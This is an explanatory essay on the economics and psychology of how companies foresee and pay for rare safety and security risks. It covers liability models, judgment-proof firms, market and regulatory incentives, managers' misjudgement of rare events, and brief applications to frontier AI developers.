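# Do Companies Foresee and Pay for Security and Safety Risks? Evidence from Software, Other Industries and AI

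## What would it mean for a company to foresee and price a risk?

Companies can do great harm when their products or operations fail. A software flaw can let criminals copy the records of millions of people, a chemical can leak into a town's drinking water, or an aircraft can crash. Companies can make most such failures less likely by spending on testing, maintenance and staff. Since the early 1970s, economists and legal scholars have studied whether companies spend the right amount on prevention and what leads them to do so. The question now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their worst failures would mostly harm people who are not their customers.

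The familiar argument that companies will look after safety on their own, because disasters are expensive, depends on three conditions. The people in charge need a roughly accurate belief about how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The company has to bear the cost of that harm, rather than leaving it to neighbours, customers or taxpayers. And somebody has to act on both the belief and the cost, by approving the budget or holding back the product. Foreseeing a risk means getting the belief right, and pricing it means counting its expected cost in decisions about spending, products, premiums or share values. A company can foresee a risk perfectly and still leave most of it out of its prices if others bear most of the cost.

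A company has no beliefs beyond those of its people, so its "belief" here means the estimate its decision-makers use. An engineer's private worry does not count, even if lawyers later find a memo recording it.

### The standard model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the central economic model. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and H the total harm an accident would do. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the harm, p(x)H. The full cost of the risk to everyone is therefore

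x + p(x)H,

and efficient precaution is the value of x that makes this sum as small as possible. At that point one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

The company instead minimises x + q(x)D, where q is its managers' estimate of the probability and D is the amount they expect the company to pay. If q equals p and D equals H, the two sums are the same and self-interest leads the company to take efficient precautions. Strict liability sets D equal to H because it makes an injurer pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was.

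Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if a court finds that its care fell below a set standard. If the court sets that standard at the efficient level, the company will take the same care as under strict liability, since spending more would gain it nothing and spending less would expose it to the whole expected loss. Shavell credits these results to a 1973 paper by Brown. Under strict liability a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must also work out what efficient care would have been. Negligence also leads a company to do too much of the risky activity, though it takes proper care each time, because it does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

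All this assumes that companies are rational and fully informed and that courts work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, starts from the same ideal case, lists the ways reality departs from it, and applies the analysis to frontier AI. Some of these departures, such as overconfidence, distort q. Others lower D, because a company may own too little to pay for the harm it could do or may count on a government rescue.

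A company may fail to act on a risk even when its estimates of q and D are right. In *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability*, Shavell considers the limits on how severely corporations can penalise their employees. An employee who skips an inspection may lose no more than a job, even if the resulting judgment would ruin the company.

### Two companies that turn down the same safeguard

Suppose a failure has a 1% chance each year and would do $500 million of harm, of which the company would pay $100 million. The other $400 million is an external cost, meaning harm to other people for which nobody compensates them. A safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve the chance of failure.

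The expected loss to everyone is $5 million a year. The safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $2.5 million of that loss, so it is worth buying for society as a whole. But it lowers the company's own expected bill only from $1 million to $0.5 million, so even a company with perfect foresight would decline to buy it.

Another company would have to pay the whole $500 million, but its managers put the yearly chance at 0.2%. They expect the safeguard to lower that to 0.1%. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is again worth $0.5 million a year, so they decline the safeguard too.

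| Chance the managers believe in | Amount the company would pay | Yearly saving they expect | Buys at $2m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | $500m | $2.5m | Yes |
| 1% (correct) | $100m | $0.5m | No |
| 0.2% | $500m | $0.5m | No |
| 0.2% | $100m | $0.1m | No |

The companies in the second and third rows look identical from outside because neither buys the safeguard. The well-informed company would buy it once its share of the harm reached $400 million, and better information would not change its decision. The mistaken company would buy it once its managers put the chance of harm at 0.8%, so it needs a better estimate, perhaps from testing or incident records.

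In principle, a court could make up for a company's mistaken belief by charging it more. Damages of $2 billion would make the safeguard look worth its price even to a company that puts the chance of harm at 0.2%. But a well-informed company facing the same damages would be willing to pay up to $10 million a year for a safeguard that prevents $2.5 million of harm. The company in the last row would still decline the safeguard if only its beliefs or only its bill were corrected.

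A regulator could order every company to install the safeguard, whatever its managers believe about the risk and however much it would have to pay for the harm. The regulator would then have to know that the safeguard is worth $2 million. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* shows that when some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full, combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone.

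### What a disaster proves

Suppose 200 companies all buy the safeguard, and no further precaution is worth its cost. Each still has a 0.5% chance of failing in any given year, so on average one fails every year and does $500 million of harm, even though none of them spent too little.

In *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?*, Romanosky applies this reasoning to data breaches, arguing that they do not establish under-investment and that an absence of breaches would suggest companies were spending too much. Critics often treat each breach as proof of poor security, which assumes that the right level of security is perfect security. Romanosky adds that researchers have made little effort to test whether companies already take appropriate care, and that their tools for measuring security risk may be too crude for such a test.

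The point about absent breaches holds for a whole industry but is weak for a single company. If the yearly chance of failure is 1%, a company that never buys the safeguard still has about a 60% chance of avoiding failure for fifty years, compared with about 78% if it buys the safeguard. When failures are rare, a clean record is therefore poor evidence of care. Romanosky's argument removes one bad reason for thinking that spending is inadequate, but it doesn't show that spending is adequate.

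People also judge a risk differently once they know how things turned out. American courts often describe reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is liable for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the injury's size. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford undergraduates to apply it. In the scenario, a city had to decide whether to pay $100,000 a year for a winter bridge operator who could prevent a $1 million flood, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard practically the same evidence at a trial, after a flood had happened.

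Twenty-four percent of the students who judged in advance would have hired the operator, while 57% of those who judged afterwards held that the city should have hired one. The judge warned some of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no detectable difference.

The participants were students who decided alone, without jury deliberation or instructions on the burden of proof, so the gap may be a different size in real trials. The experiment also does not show which group was closer to the truth. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate the likelihood of events that have not yet happened, in which case part of the gap came from the planners' error.

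The outcome is still worth considering. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that bad decisions tend to produce worse outcomes than good ones, so a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. The evidence is stronger when the missing precaution would have made failure much less likely. Suppose half of all companies have a safeguard and fail 0.5% of the time, while the other half lack it and fail 1% of the time. A failure then raises the probability that the company lacked the safeguard from 50% to 67%. If companies without it were ten times as likely to fail, the probability would rise to 91%.

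Studying only disasters also makes it impossible to tell how often warnings are followed by no failure. Suppose engineers at 1,000 companies write memos warning of a failure, and ten of those companies suffer it within the year. A researcher who examines only the ten disasters will find an ignored warning in each, but will miss the 990 warnings that were not followed by a failure that year.

### Four kinds of evidence

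To find out which risks companies foresee and price, researchers have relied mainly on share prices, companies' actions after their own failures, internal documents, and natural experiments.

The share-price method is the event study, which *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains in detail. The researcher picks an event, such as the announcement of a breach, and an event window of a day or more around it. The researcher then estimates how the company's shares usually move with the market, using an earlier stretch of trading, often 120 or 250 days. The abnormal return is the actual return in the window minus the return expected from that relationship. If a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and it drops 4.2% on a day when the market drops 1%, the abnormal return is −3%, which is a loss of $300 million for a company worth $10 billion.

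One company's abnormal return could be due to chance, so researchers average over many companies. Measuring returns over short windows makes effects much easier to detect. In MacKinlay's calculations, a test on 50 companies has a 94% chance of detecting a true effect of 1% with daily returns, but only a 12% chance with monthly returns. The method works badly when investors partly expected the news or when the news has no clear date, as with a regulation that politicians debate for months. *Event Studies*, a chapter in an online textbook, points out that abnormal returns are only descriptive in themselves, and that interpreting them as the effect of the event requires further assumptions.

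Even a perfect event study measures only the loss to shareholders, which is D in the model. The share price does not reflect the $400 million that falls on other people. A sharp fall in the price also does not show that investors had overlooked the risk. If they knew of a 1% chance of a $100 million bill, they would have marked the company down by $1 million in advance, and its value would still drop by the other $99 million when the bill came.

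A company's response to its own failure is better evidence of what it believed about the risk. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which a fully informed company that is not short of money should not change its policies after a successful attack, because it has learned nothing new. If companies regularly spend more on security after an attack, they probably underestimated the risk beforehand.

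However, a company can underestimate a risk without being careless. For example, the managers of a fully liable company might think the yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1%. Their average estimate is 0.6%, which is too low to justify buying the $2 million safeguard. One failure should raise the estimate to about 0.87%, which is high enough. They would then buy the safeguard, even though their earlier reasoning was sound. New spending may also be a response to pressure from customers or regulators, and a company that changes nothing may have known all along that other people would pay.

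Internal documents are the best evidence of what managers thought at the time. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, read thousands of them from lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont, which for decades released a toxic chemical used in making Teflon. The earlier working-paper version lists four rival explanations for such an outcome: ignorance, an unexpected turn of events, bad governance, or a rational decision to pollute. These match the distinctions above quite closely. Ignorance is a failure of belief, an unexpected turn of events is bad luck, bad governance is a failure to act on what the company knows, and rational pollution happens because the company does not bear the full cost.

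Shapira and Zingales conclude from the documents that DuPont's insiders expected a very large legal penalty if the company was caught. They could not confirm how likely the executives thought that was, and whether polluting looked profitable depends on that probability. They chose DuPont because, in theory, a wealthy, reputation-conscious company is one of the least likely to behave this way. The case is therefore good evidence that such behavior can happen, but they make no claim about how common it is. Researchers usually get documents like these through lawsuits, so studies that rely on them tend to cover only disasters.

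A natural experiment is a change in law or circumstance that affects some companies and not others, as when one state raises damages and its neighbour does not. By comparing the two groups before and after the change, researchers can estimate how bearing more of the cost of harm affects companies' safety. In the worked example, if a law raised the company's share from $100 million to $500 million, managers with accurate beliefs would buy the safeguard, but managers who put the risk at 0.2% would still refuse. If companies respond to such a change by improving safety, it is therefore a sign that they had some grasp of the risk and had not been bearing all of its cost. If they do not respond, the reason is harder to identify. Managers may have underrated the danger, courts may seldom have enforced the law, or the companies may already have been careful enough.

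The method also requires many accidents to count, as there are with workplace injuries and car crashes. With a tail risk, a very unlikely failure that would do very large harm, decades can pass without a single case in either group, so researchers have to measure safety spending or minor incidents instead.

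## Why might a company that understands a risk still spend too little on it?

The well-informed company in the worked example turned down the safeguard because it expected to pay only a fifth of the harm. For very large failures the fraction can be far smaller. So suppose managers estimate the probability correctly, and consider only D, the amount they expect the company to pay. Roughly,

D = r × d × min(L, W).

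Here r is the chance that victims or officials succeed in holding the company responsible, d is a discount for paying late, L is the liability a court would impose, and W is the company's wealth. The term min(L, W) is the smaller of the two, since a company cannot pay more than it has.

A company worth $50 billion might sell a product that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $250 million of expected harm a year. The company itself would save much less, and each term in the formula reduces that saving.

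| What the company takes into account | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|
| The full harm of $500bn | $250m |
| A court would award only $300bn | $150m |
| The company has only $50bn | $25m |
| It has a 50% chance of escaping responsibility | $12.5m |
| It would pay ten years later, discounted at 7% a year | $6.4m |

A company's liability is less than the harm it causes when a statute limits damages or the law gives some victims no claim. Its chance of escaping responsibility depends on how easily victims can identify and prove who hurt them. Delay helps the company because it can invest the money in the meantime. At 7% a year, a dollar due in ten years costs about 51 cents today. With all four terms included, this company would refuse to spend $20 million a year on a safeguard worth $250 million to society.

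Which term matters most depends on the kind of harm. For the company in the table, a law that raised the award from $300 billion to $500 billion would not increase its loss, because a $50 billion award would already take everything it has. Its wealth would easily cover a $10 million accident, so only the other terms matter in that case. A toxic chemical like DuPont's can cause illnesses that appear long after exposure and are hard to trace to one factory, so both r and d may be low.

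Multiplying the terms together is a simplification. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, treats escaping responsibility and being unable to pay as separate problems and finds that they may partly offset each other when they occur together.

### The judgment-proof problem

An injurer is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model of strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and care rises with wealth. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect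 from studies of environmental harm, including one on oil and gas drilling in Texas.

Companies also have some control over how much they stand to lose. Miceli and Segerson (2002) point out in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that firms may be able to organise themselves to shield their assets from liability. A parent company could, for example, put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

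A government could respond by barring anyone with too few assets from the activity. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the best minimum is lower than the full harm the activity could cause, because a higher one would shut out some people whose activity is worth more than its expected harm.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule. Suppose the safeguard in the running example costs $40 million a year and courts require it as the standard of care. Under strict liability, the $50 billion company would not buy it, because it would save the company only $25 million a year. Under negligence, the company would buy it, because meeting the standard frees the company from its whole expected loss of $50 million a year.

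Negligence can lose this advantage if courts also ask whether the missing safeguard caused the accident. Half of the failures would have happened even with the safeguard, so a company without it would pay only for the other half, and installing it would again save the company just $25 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that negligence is not always better than strict liability when courts consider causation.

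Having few assets can also lead a company to take more care. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) showed that an injurer at risk of bankruptcy may spend too little or too much when care costs money. Miceli and Segerson explain why with a simplified version of Beard's model. Victims cannot collect money that the company has already spent on care. If the company has a 40% chance of an accident that would ruin it, it has a 40% chance of losing each dollar anyway, so a dollar spent on care costs it only 60 cents on average.

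This discount encourages safety spending, but the company also ignores any harm beyond what it can pay, which discourages it. Their equations imply that a company unable to pay in full overspends only if its assets after paying for care exceed a fraction 1 − p of the harm, where p is the chance of an accident at the efficient level of care. If p is 40%, a company that could pay 70% of the harm would spend too much. If p is 0.1%, the company would need to be able to pay more than 99.9%. The company in the running example could pay only 10%, and its discount on safety spending is about a tenth of a cent per dollar. Beard's effect is therefore real for small, accident-prone businesses but almost disappears for tail risks.

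Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, distinguish between making an accident less likely and making it less harmful. A pilot's care affects only the chance of a crash, for example, while a motorist's care affects both the chance of hitting a pedestrian and how badly the pedestrian is hurt. They show that potential bankruptcy can lead a company to spend too much on making accidents less likely, but never too much on measures that only limit the damage. The company may even overspend on prevention while spending nothing on limiting the damage.

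Suppose the $50 billion company could install a system that leaves the 0.1% chance unchanged but reduces the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion. The system would be worth $400 million a year to society but nothing to the company, because either amount would bankrupt it. Even a system that cut the harm to $40 billion, which the company could pay in full, would be worth only $10 million a year to the company.

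When a company goes bankrupt, its owners may lose future profits as well as current assets. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the prospect of this loss can lead companies to take more care, sometimes more than is efficient. But when weak sales threaten a company more than accidents do, it takes even less care than its lack of assets alone would suggest. For example, a struggling company may skip maintenance to get through the year.

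### Buyers, rivals and managers

Even a company with plenty of money may find safety unprofitable, for instance because buyers may be unable to tell which products are safe. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) imagine a $25 guard that reduces a chainsaw owner's expected accident losses by $100. If buyers understand this, they'll pay the extra $25, and manufacturers will fit the guard without a law requiring it.

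Now suppose buyers can't tell a working guard from a useless one. If half the saws have working guards, buyers will pay at most $50 extra for any saw, because on average a guard saves them that much. A manufacturer that fits a useless guard gets the same price as its careful rivals and saves the cost of a working one. As more manufacturers do this, buyers lower what they will pay, until nobody can recover the cost of a working guard. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* described this process using the example of used cars. Warranties and independent testing can prevent it if buyers trust them.

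Competition to launch first can also lead a company to spend too little on safety, even when everyone can see how safe its product is. Suppose six more months of testing would halve the risk in the running example for a year. That is worth at most $25 million to the company, but launching late would lose it $200 million in profits to a competitor, so it will launch without the extra testing. If both companies waited, neither would lose its place to the other, but neither can count on the other to wait. Models of AI competition start from situations like this. Trout adds that competing to be first doesn't reduce safety spending in every industry. The effect depends on whether spending on safety or on something else does more to win the market.

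Some safety work is research whose results other companies can easily copy. If a $60 million research programme would save each of five companies $20 million in expected losses, it is worth $100 million to them together but costs more than any one of them would save. Each would prefer to wait for another to pay for it.

Competition can discourage research even when nobody copies it, because a company pays for research once, however many units it sells. A research programme that saves $1 per unit would save $100 million a year for a single company selling 100 million units, but only $20 million for each of five companies selling 20 million. The programme can therefore be worthwhile for the single company but not for any of the five. There is little evidence on whether this happens. According to Trout, one study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution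 control, but later work contradicted it.

An accident at one company can also damage the reputation of a whole industry. Suppose five equal-sized companies would each lose $2 billion in business after a disaster at any one of them. A company deciding whether to prevent a disaster would ignore the $8 billion its competitors would lose. Its own $2 billion loss still gives it some reason to be careful, and in the models Trout reviews, a shared reputation can partly make up for buyers' poor information. But the incentive weakens as the number of companies grows, since each one bears a smaller share of the damage.

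Managers may have shorter time horizons than their companies. An executive who cuts a safeguard costing $20 million a year raises annual reported profit by that amount. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, the executive has about a 99.5% chance of getting through a five-year term without one. John Downer, a scholar of technological risk whom Trout quotes, argues that short terms in office and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. Trout also cites a large body of sociological research in which managers resisted safety spending that conflicted with profit, though some of that spending may not have been worth its cost.

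Finally, a company may expect the government to rescue it. This is a form of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss. If the $50 billion company sees a 50% chance of a rescue, it has only $25 billion at stake on average, and halving the risk is worth $12.5 million a year to it rather than $25 million. Governments struggle to rule out rescues in advance because they may be unwilling to let an essential industry collapse after a disaster. The belief that some banks were too big to fail created this kind of moral hazard in the 2008 financial crisis.

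### The case that markets and regulators already do most of the work

These problems might matter little if companies lose so many customers after an accident that they have to be careful anyway. Polinsky and Shavell make this argument about product liability, manufacturers' legal responsibility for harm to their customers. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after its products killed one person and made about sixty others ill. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own.

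Penalties like these don't require a lawsuit or take ten years to arrive. They can also be larger than the harm justifies, as the Audi case suggests, since the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Customers also reward safety, and Volvo has been able to charge more for its cars, apparently because of their safety record and features. Large companies have particular reason to protect their reputations because they often sell many different products and expect to be in business for a long time.

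Tylenol also shows how a company can win customers back. Its owner, Johnson & Johnson, introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons, and Tylenol's market share had recovered to 24% by the end of the year.

Regulators add to this pressure. American rules cover car crashworthiness, drug testing and aircraft maintenance, among many other things, and Polinsky and Shavell cite studies crediting car safety standards with large reductions in deaths. Where regulation already makes products safer, making manufacturers legally liable for accidents adds less safety. Product liability is also expensive, since the two sides spend an average of more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

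Polinsky and Shavell support the argument with studies of three industries. Liability and defence costs for makers of small private aircraft rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents fell less steeply than before. For motor vehicles, John Graham found no detectable effect of product liability on deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and found that manufacturers acted mainly because of fear for their reputations and pressure from regulators, though lawsuits may have hastened some of the changes. Lawsuits against manufacturers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

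More liability could make people less safe. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study which found that strict liability reduced sales of new private planes, so people flew older and more dangerous ones.

These studies are good evidence that liability did not transform safety in the industries they cover, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference, because regulation and technology were changing at the same time. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the literature is small and that market forces and regulation may be unusually strong in these three industries. The lack of a response to liability also does not show that the products were already safe enough.

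Some economic models even predict that companies will spend too much on safety. When two products are close substitutes, a small improvement in safety can attract many of a rival's customers. A company might spend $50 million on a feature that prevents $30 million of harm because it also wins $60 million in profit that a rival would have earned. That profit only moves from one company to another, so society as a whole doesn't gain from it. In the models Trout reviews, companies whose products are less interchangeable tend to spend too little instead. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* notes that safer products also cost more, so buyers lose out if they value the extra safety less than the increase in price.

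### Customers and strangers

The argument for relying on markets depends on customers learning about the harm and caring enough to stop buying. Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to respond less when losses are small, rare, hard to trace to a product, delayed by years, or concealed. They expect customers to have better information about widely sold products, because journalists and regulators watch a popular car more closely than a space heater from a small local manufacturer.

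When the victims are strangers, the market may not respond at all. Polinsky and Shavell give the examples of fishermen harmed by an oil spill and homeowners injured by an explosion at a chemical factory. The fishermen can't punish the oil company by taking their business elsewhere, because they aren't its customers. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell think the case for making companies pay is stronger for harm to strangers than for harm to customers, even though lawsuits are just as expensive.

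A company's failures can harm its customers, who bought or use its product, and third parties, who have no dealings with it. An airliner crash can kill both passengers and people on the ground, so the passengers' concern for their own safety also protects the people below. Third parties are most exposed when customers would barely notice the failure. After an oil spill, for example, drivers can still buy the same petrol as before.

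Trout classifies accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent they are. Combining his examples with the incentives above gives a prediction for each type of accident.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A power tool without a safety feature injures its users. Incentives are strong if buyers can see the danger. | A waste site regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. Incentives depend on courts and regulators tracing the leaks. |
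| **Rare and very large** | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. Buyers react strongly, but the company may be unable to pay for all the harm. | A nuclear reactor melts down or an oil rig causes a major spill. Incentives are weakest. |

Nearly every problem described above gets worse towards the bottom right of the table, where the harm is more likely to exceed the company's wealth, a manager is more likely to leave before the harm occurs, and no customer has a direct reason to pay for prevention. Regulators can still require safeguards in these cases, but they have limited budgets and knowledge, and the companies they oversee may gain influence over them.

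If companies respond to these incentives, they should do most to prevent frequent, visible harm to customers and least to prevent rare harm to third parties. The best evidence against this prediction would be an industry that sharply reduced rare disasters affecting third parties before any law, regulator or insurer gave it a reason to.

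## How well do managers judge rare and unfamiliar failures?

A company that would have to pay for all the harm it does has the right incentives. It may still turn down a worthwhile safeguard because its managers underestimate the chance of failure, as the mistaken company in the worked example did.

Researchers can't observe managers' estimates of risk directly, so they have interviewed executives, given managers decisions to make in experiments, and studied the financial decisions people make when the true risk has not changed or when their jobs give them no reason to misrepresent their beliefs.

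### Small chances treated as zero

In *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, Kunreuther and Useem (2018) draw on interviews with directors, executives and managers at more than a hundred large American companies in the S&P 500. They conclude that decision-makers often judge a rare disaster too unlikely to worry about and then stop thinking about it. Kunreuther told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies put very little emphasis on low-probability events.

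Managers don't have time to study every possible hazard, so some threshold is reasonable, but it should depend on the size of the loss as well as its probability. A manager who ignores any chance below 1% a year will ignore a 0.5% chance of losing $500 million, an expected loss of $2.5 million a year. The same manager may worry about a 5% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of only $50,000. Kunreuther and Useem suggest describing risks over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance is the same risk as a 26% chance over thirty years, but the higher figure may get a manager's attention.

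Interviews are a weak way to measure such errors. Kunreuther told BRINK News, in *Which Biases Are Impacting Your Decision Making*, that the interviewers asked each executive about the most adverse event or risk. An executive who describes a past disaster knows the outcome and may misremember how likely it seemed beforehand. Nobody knows the true chance of most corporate disasters, so the interviews also can't show how far off anyone's estimate was.

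### After a nearby disaster

Hurricanes are an exception, because scientists have long records of them. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied 11,948 American companies between 1987 and 2011, and 15 hurricanes that each did more than $5 billion of damage. They compared companies with headquarters just outside a disaster zone, which the hurricane had missed only by luck, with companies farther away. The hurricane gave managers of the nearby companies no new information about their risk, because hurricane frequency has shown no trend since 1850 and one strike does not make another more likely soon afterwards.

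Companies hold cash partly to protect themselves against sudden losses, so Dessaint and Matray used cash holdings as a sign of how much danger managers saw. Two quarters after a hurricane, the neighbouring companies had increased their cash by about 1.2% of total assets compared with the distant ones, or $15 million on average. The increase then shrank and had disappeared within two years. At the peak, a company's official filings were also 62% more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk, and this effect faded over the same period.

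Dessaint and Matray argue that $15 million was far too much. Companies struck by a hurricane lost $14 million in market value on average. The neighbouring companies had a 6% to 9% chance of being struck, depending on which hurricanes are counted, so their expected loss was only $0.8 million to $1.3 million. By this measure, managers acted as if their company was certain to be struck.

That comparison exaggerates the mistake. A company still owns its cash reserve, unlike the money it spends on insurance premiums. To cover a $14 million loss, it needs about $14 million in reserve, whether the chance of loss is 6% or 60%. The cost of the reserve is what the money could have earned elsewhere. Dessaint and Matray do find that this cost mattered, because cash earned poor returns and investors valued the companies' extra cash less after the hurricane.

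The timing is better evidence of a mistake. If $15 million was the right reserve after the hurricane, it was also the right reserve beforehand and two years later, because the risk did not change. Managers who had learned that hurricanes were more dangerous than they thought would have kept most of the money. In the earlier example, managers unsure whether their yearly chance of failure was 0.2% or 1% raised their estimate from 0.6% to 0.867% after one failure. Two years without another failure should lower it only to 0.865%.

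Companies far from the damage also raised their cash holdings if they were at risk of hurricanes themselves, as did American companies in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. Disruption to the regional economy, which would give companies near a hurricane a good reason to hold cash for a while, would not explain these increases. It should also have had an effect after every hurricane, but companies raised their cash by about 2.1% of assets after their first narrow escape, 1.9% after their second, and hardly at all from the third onwards.

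In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that this kind of behaviour comes from the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example. A disaster therefore seems likely after a recent one nearby, and unlikely when nobody has seen one for years. Dessaint and Matray found signs of neglect in quiet times too. Companies exposed to hurricanes did not usually hold more cash than others when the probability of a strike was below 10–15%. They caution that other differences between the companies could explain this.

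Professional investors seem to react similarly. *Saliency Bias In Mutual Fund Portfolios* (Alok and Kumar) found that fund managers close to a disaster zone shifted their portfolios away from companies in it more than distant managers did, and that better local information did not explain the difference. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) examined 357,649 votes by funds on environmental proposals and found that a fund was more likely to support them right after a hurricane hit its home area, even at companies the hurricane had not affected. Those votes may have been sensible, but the arguments for most of them were probably just as good before the hurricane.

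### Near misses counted as successes

A company can also have a near miss in its own operations, when a fault that could have caused a disaster happens to do no harm. These small failures could be valuable warnings, and *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, describes them as a common part of daily business.

Suppose managers think their plant is equally likely to be a safe one, where a dangerous fault occurs in 2% of years, or a risky one, where it occurs in 20%. In both kinds of plant, one fault in ten causes a disaster. One year a fault occurs but does no harm. This is ten times as likely in a risky plant, so the managers should be 91% sure that theirs is risky. Their estimate of the yearly chance of disaster should rise from 1.1% to about 1.8%. But if they record only that the year passed without a disaster, their estimate will fall slightly.

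Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that people tend to treat a near miss like a success. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not.

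The participants didn't necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the situation felt less dangerous to the participants. If so, a company could have the correct probability in its risk assessment and still make decisions as if the danger were smaller.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent people from taking less care after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research in which both professional risk experts and members of the public did so after near misses involving floods or possible hurricanes. In one example, a house survived only because of where the trees around it stood.

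These results seem to contradict the hurricane study, in which narrow escapes made managers more cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) offers a way to reconcile them. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. A hurricane that wrecks the next county is obviously a disaster that almost happened, whereas managers can more easily take a faulty valve that does no damage as proof that the plant can cope.

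All of this evidence comes from experiments in which people had little at stake, so it is better evidence of how people interpret near misses than of how often companies misinterpret them. Engineers who investigate faults for a living may also work under rules that require a response to every fault.

### Optimism among insiders

Kunreuther and Useem also warn managers against assuming that a disaster "will not happen to us". This kind of optimism is hard to study because managers have reasons to sound confident. In August 2007, for example, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors it was hard to see any realistic scenario in which the company would lose even a dollar on certain mortgage deals. Mortgage-related losses helped bring on a global financial crisis a year later, but we can't tell from his statement alone whether he believed what he told investors.

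*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) avoided this problem by studying how people in the mortgage business bought and sold their own homes. It sampled 400 mid-level managers from the guest list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of bundling loans into securities for investors. Many of these managers were responsible for valuing mortgage securities. If they knew that house prices were about to crash, they had good reason to sell their second homes, or at least not to buy more property.

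Cheng and colleagues compared them with 400 financial analysts who covered companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. Public records showed every home each person owned from 2000 to 2010. House prices in twenty large American cities peaked in 2006 and fell by more than 30% by 2011.

| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitisation managers | Financial analysts | Lawyers |
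|---|---|---|---|
| Bought an extra home or moved to a more expensive one | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

The securitisation managers bought more property than the analysts did, and the gap remained after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes. The difference between the managers and the lawyers was small enough to be due to chance. Over the whole decade, the managers lost money on their trades compared with keeping the homes they started with, and they lost more than the analysts did.

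Among the securitisation managers, those who worked for sellers of mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than those who worked for investors. Managers at the companies whose shares did worst in the crisis also did worse than those at the companies whose shares did best. These findings are evidence against some people's argument that the banks selling the securities knew how bad they were.

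Larger bonuses could explain part of the buying. The managers' average income at the time of purchase rose by about 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. But anyone who expected a crash in their own industry should have seen those bonuses as temporary and saved more. The managers also borrowed about the same share of the purchase price as the other groups, so they don't seem to have been shifting the risk to their lenders.

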